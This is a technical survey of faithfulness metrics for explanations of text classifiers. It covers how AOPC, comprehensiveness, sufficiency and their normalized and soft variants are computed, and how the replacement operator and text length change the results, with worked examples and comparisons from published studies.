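| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Ranking B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The drops add up to 1.8 in both rows. With two labels, the prediction flips when the confidence falls below 0.5, which takes four removals under ranking A and two under ranking B. Removing the top token in ranking A lowers the confidence by a third, while removing only the top token in ranking B has no effect. Ranking B is therefore better for finding a short list of words that changes the decision, and ranking A is better for finding the single most influential word. The AOPC doesn't show which ranking suits which purpose, so it makes sense to publish the curve or the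 flip point next to it.

### Dividing by N or by N + 1

At step zero no tokens have been removed, so the drop is zero. Including this step in comprehensiveness leaves the sum unchanged but raises the divisor from N to N + 1. Zhou and Shah divide by N + 1 and Edin and colleagues divide by N, but their sums are the same for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah's scores are therefore N/(N + 1) times those of Edin and colleagues. This factor is 0.8 for a text of four tokens and 0.99 for one of 100.

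This factor is the same for every ranking of a given text, so it can't change which ranking scores best on that text. In an average over texts of different lengths, the N + 1 version gives short texts slightly less weight, which could matter only if two methods were nearly tied.

Some programs join the points with straight lines and add up the trapezoids underneath. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) showed in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that this changes the area by an amount that depends only on the two endpoints. Every ranking starts with the full text and ends with the empty one, so the difference in area between two rankings stays the same. Dropping one or both endpoints from the sum doesn't change that difference either.

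### Every step or a few percentages

For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues first used a single cut-off per dataset, removing or keeping as many top-ranked tokens as human annotators had marked on average. Each score takes only one run of the classifier, but *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that scores cannot be compared between datasets when each has its own cut-off. Average text length in ERASER's datasets ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens.

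DeYoung and colleagues therefore added a version that removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the drops in confidence. They call it AOPC too, although it samples only five points of the curve. The sum includes step zero, where no tokens are removed, so they divide by six. Even if the confidence fell from 1 to 0 at the first removal, comprehensiveness would be only 5/6, or 0.83. In the sufficiency version, the formula taken literally keeps no tokens at step zero, which adds the whole gap in confidence between the full text and the empty one. Code that skips this term will give a lower score.

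Since four of the five percentages are at or below 20%, the score depends heavily on the top of the ranking. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and only one matters. Removing it lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.1. The table shows how the two versions change with this token's rank.

| Rank of the decisive token | Average over all 100 steps | ERASER percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
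| 30 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

A method that ranks the token sixth loses 5% of its score in one version and 40% in the other. With ERASER's percentages, a method scores 0.40 if it ranks the token anywhere from sixth to tenth, and zero if it ranks the token below 50th.

The percentage steps also work differently in short and long texts. In a 16-token text, 1% is 0.16 tokens and 5% is 0.8. The five steps remove 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 tokens if the counts are rounded down, and 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 if they are rounded up. In a text of 4,761 tokens, the first step removes about 48 at once, so the order of those tokens doesn't affect the score.

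Other studies choose different points. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, use 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and also divide by six. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) removes one to five tokens from short texts and 1% to 5% from long ones, and divides by the number of steps without adding one. Scores from these studies cannot be compared with each other, even if the studies used the same model and texts.

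### Reversed signs and other curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, measure the area under the curve instead of the area over it. For their deletion score, they plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed, so a small area is good. Their insertion score is the area under the insertion curve, so a large area is good. If the areas average the same points, the conversion is simple:

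deletion area = average of f(x) − comprehensiveness,

insertion area = average of f(x) − sufficiency score.

For the either-word classifier, the deletion area is 0.9 − 0.56 = 0.34. The two forms always order attribution methods the same way on a fixed model and dataset. They can differ when the starting confidence varies, because a text that begins at 0.55 tends to have a small deletion area even if the ranking is poor.

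Metrics with the same name can differ in whether a higher score is better. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reverses the usual subtraction, so a more negative AOPC is better. *DocXEval* (2026) adds features back starting with the highest ranked and takes the area under the curve, as RISE does, but counts a lower area as better. This makes sense if the curve shows the remaining gap instead of the confidence. Huang and Chan plot the share of labels that have changed, so a large deletion area and a small insertion area are good, the opposite of RISE. A reader can usually tell which direction is better by checking which end of the scale random rankings are on.

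Papers also differ in which label's probability they plot. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses the true class instead of the predicted one. The two are the same when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, a faithful ranking puts the words that caused the mistake at the top, and removing them tends to raise the probability of the true class. Comprehensiveness is then negative, so correctly explaining an error lowers the method's score.

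Negative values can also occur with the predicted class. They mean that the classifier became more confident after losing its top-ranked tokens or, for sufficiency, that it is more confident with those tokens alone than with the full text. In ERASER's dataset of medical trial reports, gradient scores have a sufficiency of −0.138. Because lower sufficiency is considered better, this counts as a better result than zero, even though a score of zero would mean that the kept tokens preserve the confidence exactly. Classifiers can be very confident on meaningless fragments, so a strongly negative score is a reason to look at the fragments.

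### Probability and log-probability

Several studies of language models, including the 2025 evaluation framework for highlight explanations, replace f with its logarithm. A fall from 0.9 to 0.09 counts for 0.81 on the probability scale and a further fall to 0.009 for only 0.081, but each counts for 2.30 on the natural logarithm scale. A log-probability score therefore has no upper limit, and a few texts with tiny probabilities can dominate the average.

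Changing the scale can also change which ranking scores higher. Suppose a three-token text starts at a confidence of 0.9. One ranking gives confidences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05, and another gives 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05. On the probability scale, the first ranking scores higher, with an average drop of 0.62 against 0.60. On the log scale, the second scores higher, with 1.97 against 1.50, because it reaches 0.05 one step earlier.

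In a logistic regression, each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. Hama and colleagues proved that ranking the words by these amounts maximizes the area whether the curve shows probabilities or log-odds. Their proof covers any increasing function of a sum of fixed per-word amounts, including the log-probability. But it applies only to the best ranking, so which of two imperfect rankings has the larger area may still depend on the scale.

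### Four models with known limits

Comparing scores between classifiers raises a harder problem, which Edin and colleagues demonstrate with four small models. Each takes four features that are either present (1) or absent (0), and the input is (1, 1, 1, 1):

- f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄
- f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄)
- f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄)

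The two linear models are the ones from the earlier comparison of flip points. All four models output 1.0 for the full input and 0 for the empty one, so differences between them can't come from the starting or final confidence. The table shows the total drop in confidence after each removal, for the orders that give the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency.

| Model | Score | Order of removal | Drop after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Average |
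|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (linear) | comprehensiveness | x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| f₂ (linear) | comprehensiveness | x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| f₃ (OR) | comprehensiveness | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 |
| f₄ (AND) | comprehensiveness | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 |
| f₁ (linear) | sufficiency | x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
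| f₂ (linear) | sufficiency | x₁, x₂, x₄, x₃ | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |
| f₃ (OR) | sufficiency | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| f₄ (AND) | sufficiency | x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |

Both linear rankings are correct, but f₂ scores better than f₁ on comprehensiveness (0.90 versus 0.75) and on sufficiency (0.35 versus 0.50, where lower is better). This is because f₂ depends on fewer features, which also made its prediction flip sooner. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable in a model, but they argue that researchers should measure it separately, for example by the entropy of the attributions.

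The OR and AND models have no single set of true weights, so Edin and colleagues tried all 24 orders to find the best scores. Of the four models, the OR model has the lowest comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency, while the AND model has the highest comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency. The either-word and both-words classifiers showed the same pattern. Training that makes a classifier less redundant could raise the comprehensiveness of every attribution method without making any of them more faithful.

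Edin and colleagues compute sufficiency by removing the lowest-ranked features first, so the best sufficiency score is also the lowest AOPC that any order can produce. The possible scores therefore range from 0.50 to 0.75 for f₁, 0.35 to 0.90 for f₂, 0.325 to 0.60 for f₃ and 0.65 to 0.925 for f₄. A comprehensiveness of 0.65 would be middling for either linear model, the worst possible score for the AND model and impossible for the OR model.

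### Normalized AOPC

The proposed remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and text:

NAOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

The best order for comprehensiveness then scores 1 and the worst scores 0. For sufficiency, 0 is best. A score of 0.65 becomes 0.60 for f₁, 0.55 for f₂ and 0 for f₄. The formula follows Edin and colleagues' algorithm. The equation in their text instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0.

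Finding the exact limits means considering every order in which the tokens can be removed. Edin and colleagues report that their exhaustive search takes N! runs of the model, which is 479 million for 12 tokens. Far fewer runs are needed if the search reuses results, because the drop at each step depends only on which tokens are gone, not on their order of removal. The classifier can be run once on each of the 2ᴺ subsets, and the best path can then be found from the stored results. This takes 4,096 runs for 12 tokens and about a million for 20, so it is still impractical for a paragraph of ordinary length.

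For longer texts, they use beam search, keeping the B best partial orders at each step. They search twice, once for each limit, which takes about B · N² model runs in total for N tokens. With B = 5 and 100 tokens, that is 50,000 runs, compared with 100 for the ordinary score. With BERT on one A100 graphics processor, this took about a minute per text, and texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. To choose B, they start at one and keep doubling it until the limits change by less than a set threshold twice in a row.

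A beam of five was enough on most of their datasets, but AG-News, a set of short news items, needed 1,000. They suspect that AG-News classifiers depend on groups of words whose effect appears only when the whole group is removed, so a narrow beam discards the right removal order before that effect appears. They haven't tested this. If the beam is too narrow, the search finds an upper limit that is too low or a lower limit that is too high, and an attribution method could then score above 1 or below 0. A score outside that range would show that the search had failed, but scores within it wouldn't prove that the limits were right.

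Real classifiers differ as much as the toy models. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, the upper limit of AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Edin and colleagues then measured how much normalizing changed the rankings of models and of attribution methods on longer texts. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

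| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

On Yelp, normalizing changed the order of the models by sufficiency a great deal (correlation 0.47) but hardly changed the order of the attribution methods (0.97). For comprehensiveness on AG-News, the correlations are 0.25 for models and 0.90 for attribution methods. Edin and colleagues describe the larger effect on models as consistent across datasets, but normalizing did not change the order of the models by sufficiency on SNLI. They used only three models each for SNLI and AG-News. With three models, swapping one neighboring pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33,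 so the model correlations for those datasets are rough.

Normalizing changed the order of the methods because the limits vary from text to text. Rescaling gives more weight to texts with a narrow range, so a method that does well on those texts can move up when a researcher averages over the dataset. On a single text, normalizing subtracts one constant from every method's score and divides by another, so it can't reorder the methods.

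Some differences between models remained after normalizing. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, an attribution method designed for transformers, had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that break the methods' assumptions, such as that features contribute independently. If so, the gap reflects how much better current methods explain the BERT model, which the raw scores mixed with the difference in the two models' limits.

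A cheaper way to normalize is to use only the ends of the curve. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images and text, subtracts the fully perturbed value from each point and divides by the distance between the clean and fully perturbed values:

normalized value at step k = (f at step k − f at the end) / (f at the start − f at the end).

It then replaces each value on the removal curve with the lowest one so far, so the curve never rises. The method needs no search and corrects for differences in starting confidence. But it would leave the curves of all four toy models unchanged, since they already run from 1 to 0 without rising. It also fails when the starting and ending confidence are nearly equal, as they can be for texts with the classifier's default label. The running minimum also erases any recovery in confidence, including one that flips the label back.

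### Long texts

In a long text, a classifier may depend on only a few words. Once the experimenter has removed those, the measured drop stays the same at every later step, and these repeated values dominate the average. Edin and colleagues say this is probably why normalizing changed their results less on long texts.

If we add 96 tokens that have no influence to the input of f₁ and rank them below the four that do, the removal curve has drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 at the first four steps and 1.0 at the other 96. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.75 to 0.99 and the sufficiency score falls from 0.50 to 0.02, although the model and the quality of the ranking haven't changed. With the same padding, f₂ has a comprehensiveness of 0.996 and a sufficiency score of 0.014, so the large gap between the two models nearly disappears.

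The padding also hides mistakes in the ranking. Suppose a method ranks the four influential tokens of f₁ first but in reverse order. Comprehensiveness would drop from 0.75 to 0.50 in the four-token text, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 in the padded text. In a long text, the area over all steps can still show whether a method finds the influential words, but it hardly shows whether the method puts them in the right order.

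ERASER's percentages reduce this problem because they leave out most of the padding. In the 100-token text, they remove 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 tokens. The correct order scores (0.4 + 4 × 1.0)/6 = 0.73 and the reversed one scores (0.1 + 4 × 1.0)/6 = 0.68. The difference is five times as large as before, but it comes entirely from the first token. Removing fixed numbers of tokens, such as one to five, would capture more of the order at the top, though five removals might hardly change the confidence in a long text with a lot of redundant evidence.

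An average over texts of very different lengths mixes these effects. The same model and attribution method can score differently on two datasets just because one has longer texts, so researchers should either report scores by length or compare only methods tested on the same texts.

### Comparisons that an area supports

Raw areas are suitable for ranking attribution methods on one fixed model, with the same texts, steps and replacement operator. Zhou and Shah's comparison on RoBERTa is of this kind:

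| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

On this model, comprehensiveness ranks the five methods in the same order as the flip fraction did. The sufficiency scores of the top four are much closer together, so they give little reason to prefer one of those methods to another.

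Raw areas aren't comparable between models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that compare them anyway, often to show that a new architecture or training method yields more faithful explanations. They also warn against comparing two copies of a model trained with different random seeds, because small differences in the weights can shift the limits.

Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five large language models and reported that explanations often became less faithful, even where accuracy held up. The study still used raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, although two of the researchers had also worked on normalized AOPC. Removing a layer produces a new model with its own limits on these scores. A pruned model that is less confident, or that relies on more words, would score lower on comprehensiveness even if LIME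 and SHAP explained it equally well. The scores show that the pruned models respond differently to word removal, but we would need normalized scores to tell whether the explanations got worse.

Curves are also harder to compare when models split text into tokens differently. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines models that read DNA, where the experimenter masks one letter at a time. HyenaDNA's curve shows how the model responds to losing evidence. In DNABERT-2, whose tokens can cover several letters, masking one letter also changes how the model splits the surrounding letters, so the curve mixes the effects of lost evidence and changed tokens. The same could happen in ordinary text if an experimenter removes characters or word fragments and then runs the tokenizer again.

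### Order without size

The area depends only on the order in which tokens are removed. If one method gives three words scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and another gives them 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the words are removed in the same order and the areas are identical. But a user who sees the scores as a heat map would conclude from the first that one word determined the prediction, and from the second that all three contributed about equally. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't show which conclusion is right.

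The infidelity measure does use the size of the scores. To compute it, one changes the input in many random ways, predicts each change in output by adding up the scores of the altered features, and averages the squared errors. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can differ on which of two explanations is more faithful.

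For example, multiplying the true weights of the linear model f₁ by ten keeps their order, and so the perfect comprehensiveness of 0.75, but makes the predicted changes ten times too large. A second explanation gives x₂ a score of 0.36 and x₄ a score of 0.35, instead of 0.3 and 0.4, and gets the other two right. Its predictions are nearly correct, but swapping the order of x₂ and x₄ lowers comprehensiveness to 0.725. The first explanation therefore does better on comprehensiveness but worse on infidelity.

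Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two orderings of the same words differently. Hama and colleagues construct an example with three features, which could equally be words. Individually, the words add 3, 2 and 1 to a classifier's output, but the first two overlap and together add 3.5 instead of 5. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the Shapley order is 1, 2, 3. Inserting the words in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, while the order 1, 3, 2 gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which is a larger area and so a better sufficiency score. When the words are removed, the Shapley order gets the better comprehensiveness score, with total drops of 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5 compared with 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5 for the other order. The second word adds little when the first is present, but it adds more than the third when the first is absent. Hama and colleagues see no error in either measure, because a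 Shapley value averages over every order of adding the words, while an area depends on only one.

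## Choosing what replaces a removed token

Flip points and areas also depend on the replacement operator, which determines the classifier's input after a token is removed, even if that input is only a shorter text. Confidence may fall because the classifier relied on the word or because the new input is unlike anything in its training data. The operator affects how much each cause contributes and can change which attribution method scores best.

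### Lost information and unfamiliar inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can lower accuracy. They took a network that correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average color. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information a network needs, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unlike those it was trained on. Because the pixels were chosen at random, the result also shows that accuracy can fall steeply as pixels are removed even when the ranking used to choose them is worthless.

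Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for a single trained model there is no doubt that replacing the features caused the prediction to change. If the model had seen such inputs in training, it would be a different model, and how it would have reacted is a separate question.

Hase and colleagues still think out-of-distribution inputs are a problem, but for another reason. Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on the random seed and the model's prior. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and the prior is the set of tendencies the model's designers built in. They call such scores "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations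 that convey something other than what people think they convey.

One example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Replacing any word with a mask token leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it can vary with the training seed. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other gives it 0.30. The importance of "superb", measured as the drop in probability when it is masked, is then 0.05 in the first copy and 0.65 in the second.

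The reply is right about causation, but it doesn't establish whether the model's confidence fell because "superb" was removed or because of what replaced it. An experimenter can partly settle this without a second model by replacing the same word in several ways. If the confidence falls by a similar amount each time, no single replacement is likely to be responsible.

### Five ways to remove a word

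The common operators differ in what they preserve and what they add.

| Operator | Length and position | Grammar | What it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting out | text gets shorter, later words move up | often breaks | new neighbors, sometimes a new meaning |
| Mask token | unchanged | keeps a slot for a word | a symbol absent from the classifier's training examples |
| Zero embedding | unchanged | keeps a slot | a vector that belongs to no word |
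| Attention mask | other words keep their positions | leaves a gap | missing positions in the middle of a text |
| Sampled words | roughly unchanged | usually intact | new words with evidence of their own |

Deleting a token works with any classifier, including one that the experimenter can only query. Deleting "superb" from "a great and superb film" leaves "a great and film", which reads oddly but is still positive. Deleting "not" from "not bad" reverses the meaning, yet the result looks normal.

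The mask token suits BERT and RoBERTa because both were pretrained to predict masked words. The token appeared many times in their pretraining inputs, though not during fine-tuning for classification. Models that generate text from left to right, such as Llama, usually have no mask token.

A zero embedding is not a neutral replacement if the network has never received one before. BERT also adds a position vector to each word's embedding and rescales the sum, so a zeroed word can still affect its neighbors.

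The attention mask stops other tokens from reading a token. Transformers normally use it to hide the padding that brings short texts up to a common length. Hase and colleagues use it to hide words, which requires access to the model's internals. With a word hidden, the model spreads its attention over the remaining tokens, which can also change the output. To exclude that effect when embeddings are zeroed, Huang and Chan propose holding the attention weights at their values for the original text, so the output changes mainly because the word's content is missing.

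Sampling keeps the input natural. A language model proposes ways x̃ to fill the gaps, and the experimenter averages the classifier's output over them:

f(y | kept words) = Σ f(y | x̃) · p(x̃ | kept words).

The weakness of using a language model to choose the replacement is that a good one may restore what the experimenter removed. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) illustrates this with an image classifier that tells huskies from wolves by whether there is snow in the background. If a generative model fills in the background, it paints more snow, so the snow seems not to matter. If it fills in the dog, it also paints snow, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses. Similarly, if "superb" is removed from "a great and superb film", a language model will mostly suggest other words of praise. The result shows whether "superb" adds anything to what the rest of the review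 implies, but a classifier may rely on the word even when it adds nothing.

### A comparison on BERT and RoBERTa

Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, with ten random seeds for each combination. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with each of the five operators and measured accuracy. Because the operators removed the same tokens, they attribute any difference in accuracy to how far each operator moves the input away from the training data.

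The mask token and the attention mask disturbed the models least. For BERT, the better of the two beat the next-best operator by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. For RoBERTa, it did so by up to 5.48 points on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Sampling regularly trailed the best operator by more than ten points.

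Accuracy can also fall because the replacement changes the text's sentiment, even if the text doesn't look strange to the classifier. When 80% of a 19-word review is missing, the language model must fill in about 15 words, and many of them will express the wrong sentiment. The classifier may then be right about a natural text but be counted as wrong, because the text no longer has its original label. Deleting "not" causes the same kind of error. The comparison is most convincing for the mask token, the attention mask and the zero embedding, because none of these adds words or closes gaps. Of the three, the zero embedding is the hardest to justify for a classifier with ordinary training. When Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on masked inputs, the differences between the four operators they tested this way almost disappeared.

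### When the operator decides the winner

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "hardly dull" a 0.80 probability of being positive, and the following probabilities after one word is gone (all invented):

| Word removed | Cutting out | Mask token |
|---|---|---|
| hardly | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| dull | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Deleting "hardly" from "hardly dull" leaves "dull", which is plainly negative. If "hardly" is masked instead, the missing word could be "never" or "very", so the classifier's prediction is uncertain. Masking "dull" leaves "hardly" followed by a gap, which critics usually fill with praise ("hardly funny"), making the phrase negative. A ranking with "hardly" first therefore scores better if the test deletes words, and a ranking with "dull" first scores better if the test masks them. Leave-one-out would produce the first ranking if it deleted words and the second if it masked them, so it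 would score better on the test that used the same method.

Picard and colleagues proved that such reversals can occur even in a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. If removal sets a feature to zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best deletion scores. All four take the feature's value into account. If removal adds random noise between 0 and 1, the best scores go to saliency, which uses only the size of the gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

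An example with two features shows why. Their values are −10 and −0.5 and their weights are −0.1 and −0.8, so they contribute 1.0 and 0.4 to the output. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 1.0 and 0.4, which ranks the first feature higher. Adding the noise, which averages 0.5, lowers the output by 0.05 and 0.40 on average, which ranks the second higher. Both rankings are correct, since the weights are known exactly, but zeroing ranks features by how much they contribute, while adding noise ranks them by how sensitive the output is to them. The two rankings agree for models such as f₁, where every feature present has the value 1 and every weight is positive.

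Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 image network, using 11 replacement operators that included noise, fixed colors and local blurring or shuffling. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly from one operator to another. The ranking by insertion score was much more stable, but they don't consider it more reliable. An insertion curve begins with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and about 80% of the score came from images far from the training data. With every operator, methods may therefore score well for the same reason, that they quickly bring the network back to familiar images. These results are for images, but a sufficiency curve for text begins similarly, with an empty or fully masked text.

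They also measured how much information each operator removed and how unusual the resulting images were for the network. Operators that removed more information produced more unusual images. Their own alternative is an image optimized until the input to the network's last layer is close to zero. It gave a better balance between the two measures than the fixed operators, but it has to be computed separately for each network.

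In the most recent evidence from images, the choice of replacement affects which attribution method ranks best less than it affects the gap between good and bad methods. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. Its black and white replacement values lay outside the range of real scans. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for three of the attribution methods and a random ranking (lower is better).

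| Ranking | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Gradient Attention Rollout has the lowest area with black patches, Grad-CAM has the lowest with white or minimum-intensity patches, and the two tie under attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the operator, but the two methods differ by at most 0.010, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. The operator matters more for the gap to the random ranking, which is 0.009 with black patches and 0.176 with attention masking. Black patches seem to damage the prediction so much that their placement hardly matters.

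*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes subtracting the effect of general damage. Its score, symmetric relevance gain, is the difference between two performance curves, one from removing the least important tokens first and the other from removing the most important first. If an operator lowers performance by the same amount for every token it replaces, both curves fall equally and the difference stays the same. On 350 reading-comprehension questions, random rankings scored close to zero, as they should. But the subtraction can't remove damage that depends on which tokens are missing, as in "hardly dull". Picard and colleagues found that with more attribution methods and operators, the score still didn't make the rankings fully consistent.

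When two attribution methods have similar scores, it is therefore worth running the test with at least two operators, such as deleting the token and replacing it with the mask token. A lead that holds under both is much stronger evidence than a larger lead under only one.

### Removing part of a token

All of these operators remove a word entirely or leave it alone. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose soft perturbation, which also uses the size of the attribution scores. It sets a random part of each token's embedding to zero:

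x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each element of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. For sufficiency, q is the token's attribution score aᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1, so important tokens keep most of their embedding. For comprehensiveness, q is 1 − aᵢ, so important tokens lose most of it.

Let d be the fall in confidence after this perturbation, counted as zero if the confidence rises, and let d₀ be the fall when every embedding is zero. The formulas that Zhao and Aletras give then simplify to

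soft comprehensiveness = d / d₀,

soft sufficiency = 1 − d / d₀.

Higher is better for both scores, unlike the ordinary sufficiency score. Both are undefined when d₀ is zero, which can happen for texts with the classifier's default label.

Zhao and Aletras compared five attribution methods with random scores on four datasets and counted how often each measure ranked the real method above the random scores. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, against 39.4% for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency in 46.2%, against 34.9%. The soft versions did better, but choosing at random would reach 50% if there were no ties. Chan and colleagues had found 77% for ordinary comprehensiveness with BERT, so the low figures may partly reflect the attribution methods or the normalization Zhao and Aletras used. Soft comprehensiveness also varied by task, from 40.6% on reading comprehension to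 64.9% on news topics.

Soft perturbation was also meant to produce more familiar inputs. BERT's training includes a mild form of it called dropout, which zeroes about a tenth of the embedding elements at random. But in the sufficiency test, a token with a low attribution score can lose nearly its whole embedding, and the result resembles no word the model was trained on.

### Equal amounts of text

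Huang and Chan found that a method can improve its soft scores by giving every token a high attribution score. In the version they examine, each token keeps its whole embedding with probability sᵢ, its attribution score, and otherwise has it set to zero. Each run is therefore an ordinary zero-embedding test on a random selection of tokens, and the test is soft only when averaged over many runs. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the attribution scores, so a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text.

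They measured this with Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews. Grad-ELLM is their own attribution method, which combines gradients with attention.

| Attribution method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method in the test, apparently because they kept the most words. Soft comprehensiveness should also favor higher scores, since they remove more of the text, but these data show little of that bias. Random scores removed 80 words on average and integrated gradients removed 18, yet both had a soft comprehensiveness of 0.005.

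The correction raises all the scores in an explanation to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

For example, suppose method A gives four tokens scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and method B gives them 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. Uncorrected, A keeps 2 tokens on average and B keeps 1.26. With π at 0.5, A needs no change (α = 1) and B needs a square root (α = 0.5), which makes its scores identical to A's. The comparison is now fair in the amount of text kept, but the correction has erased the difference between the two sets of scores. B's top score was more than three times its second, while A's was less than twice its second, and the corrected test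 can't show which was right. Soft perturbation was introduced partly to make use of such differences.

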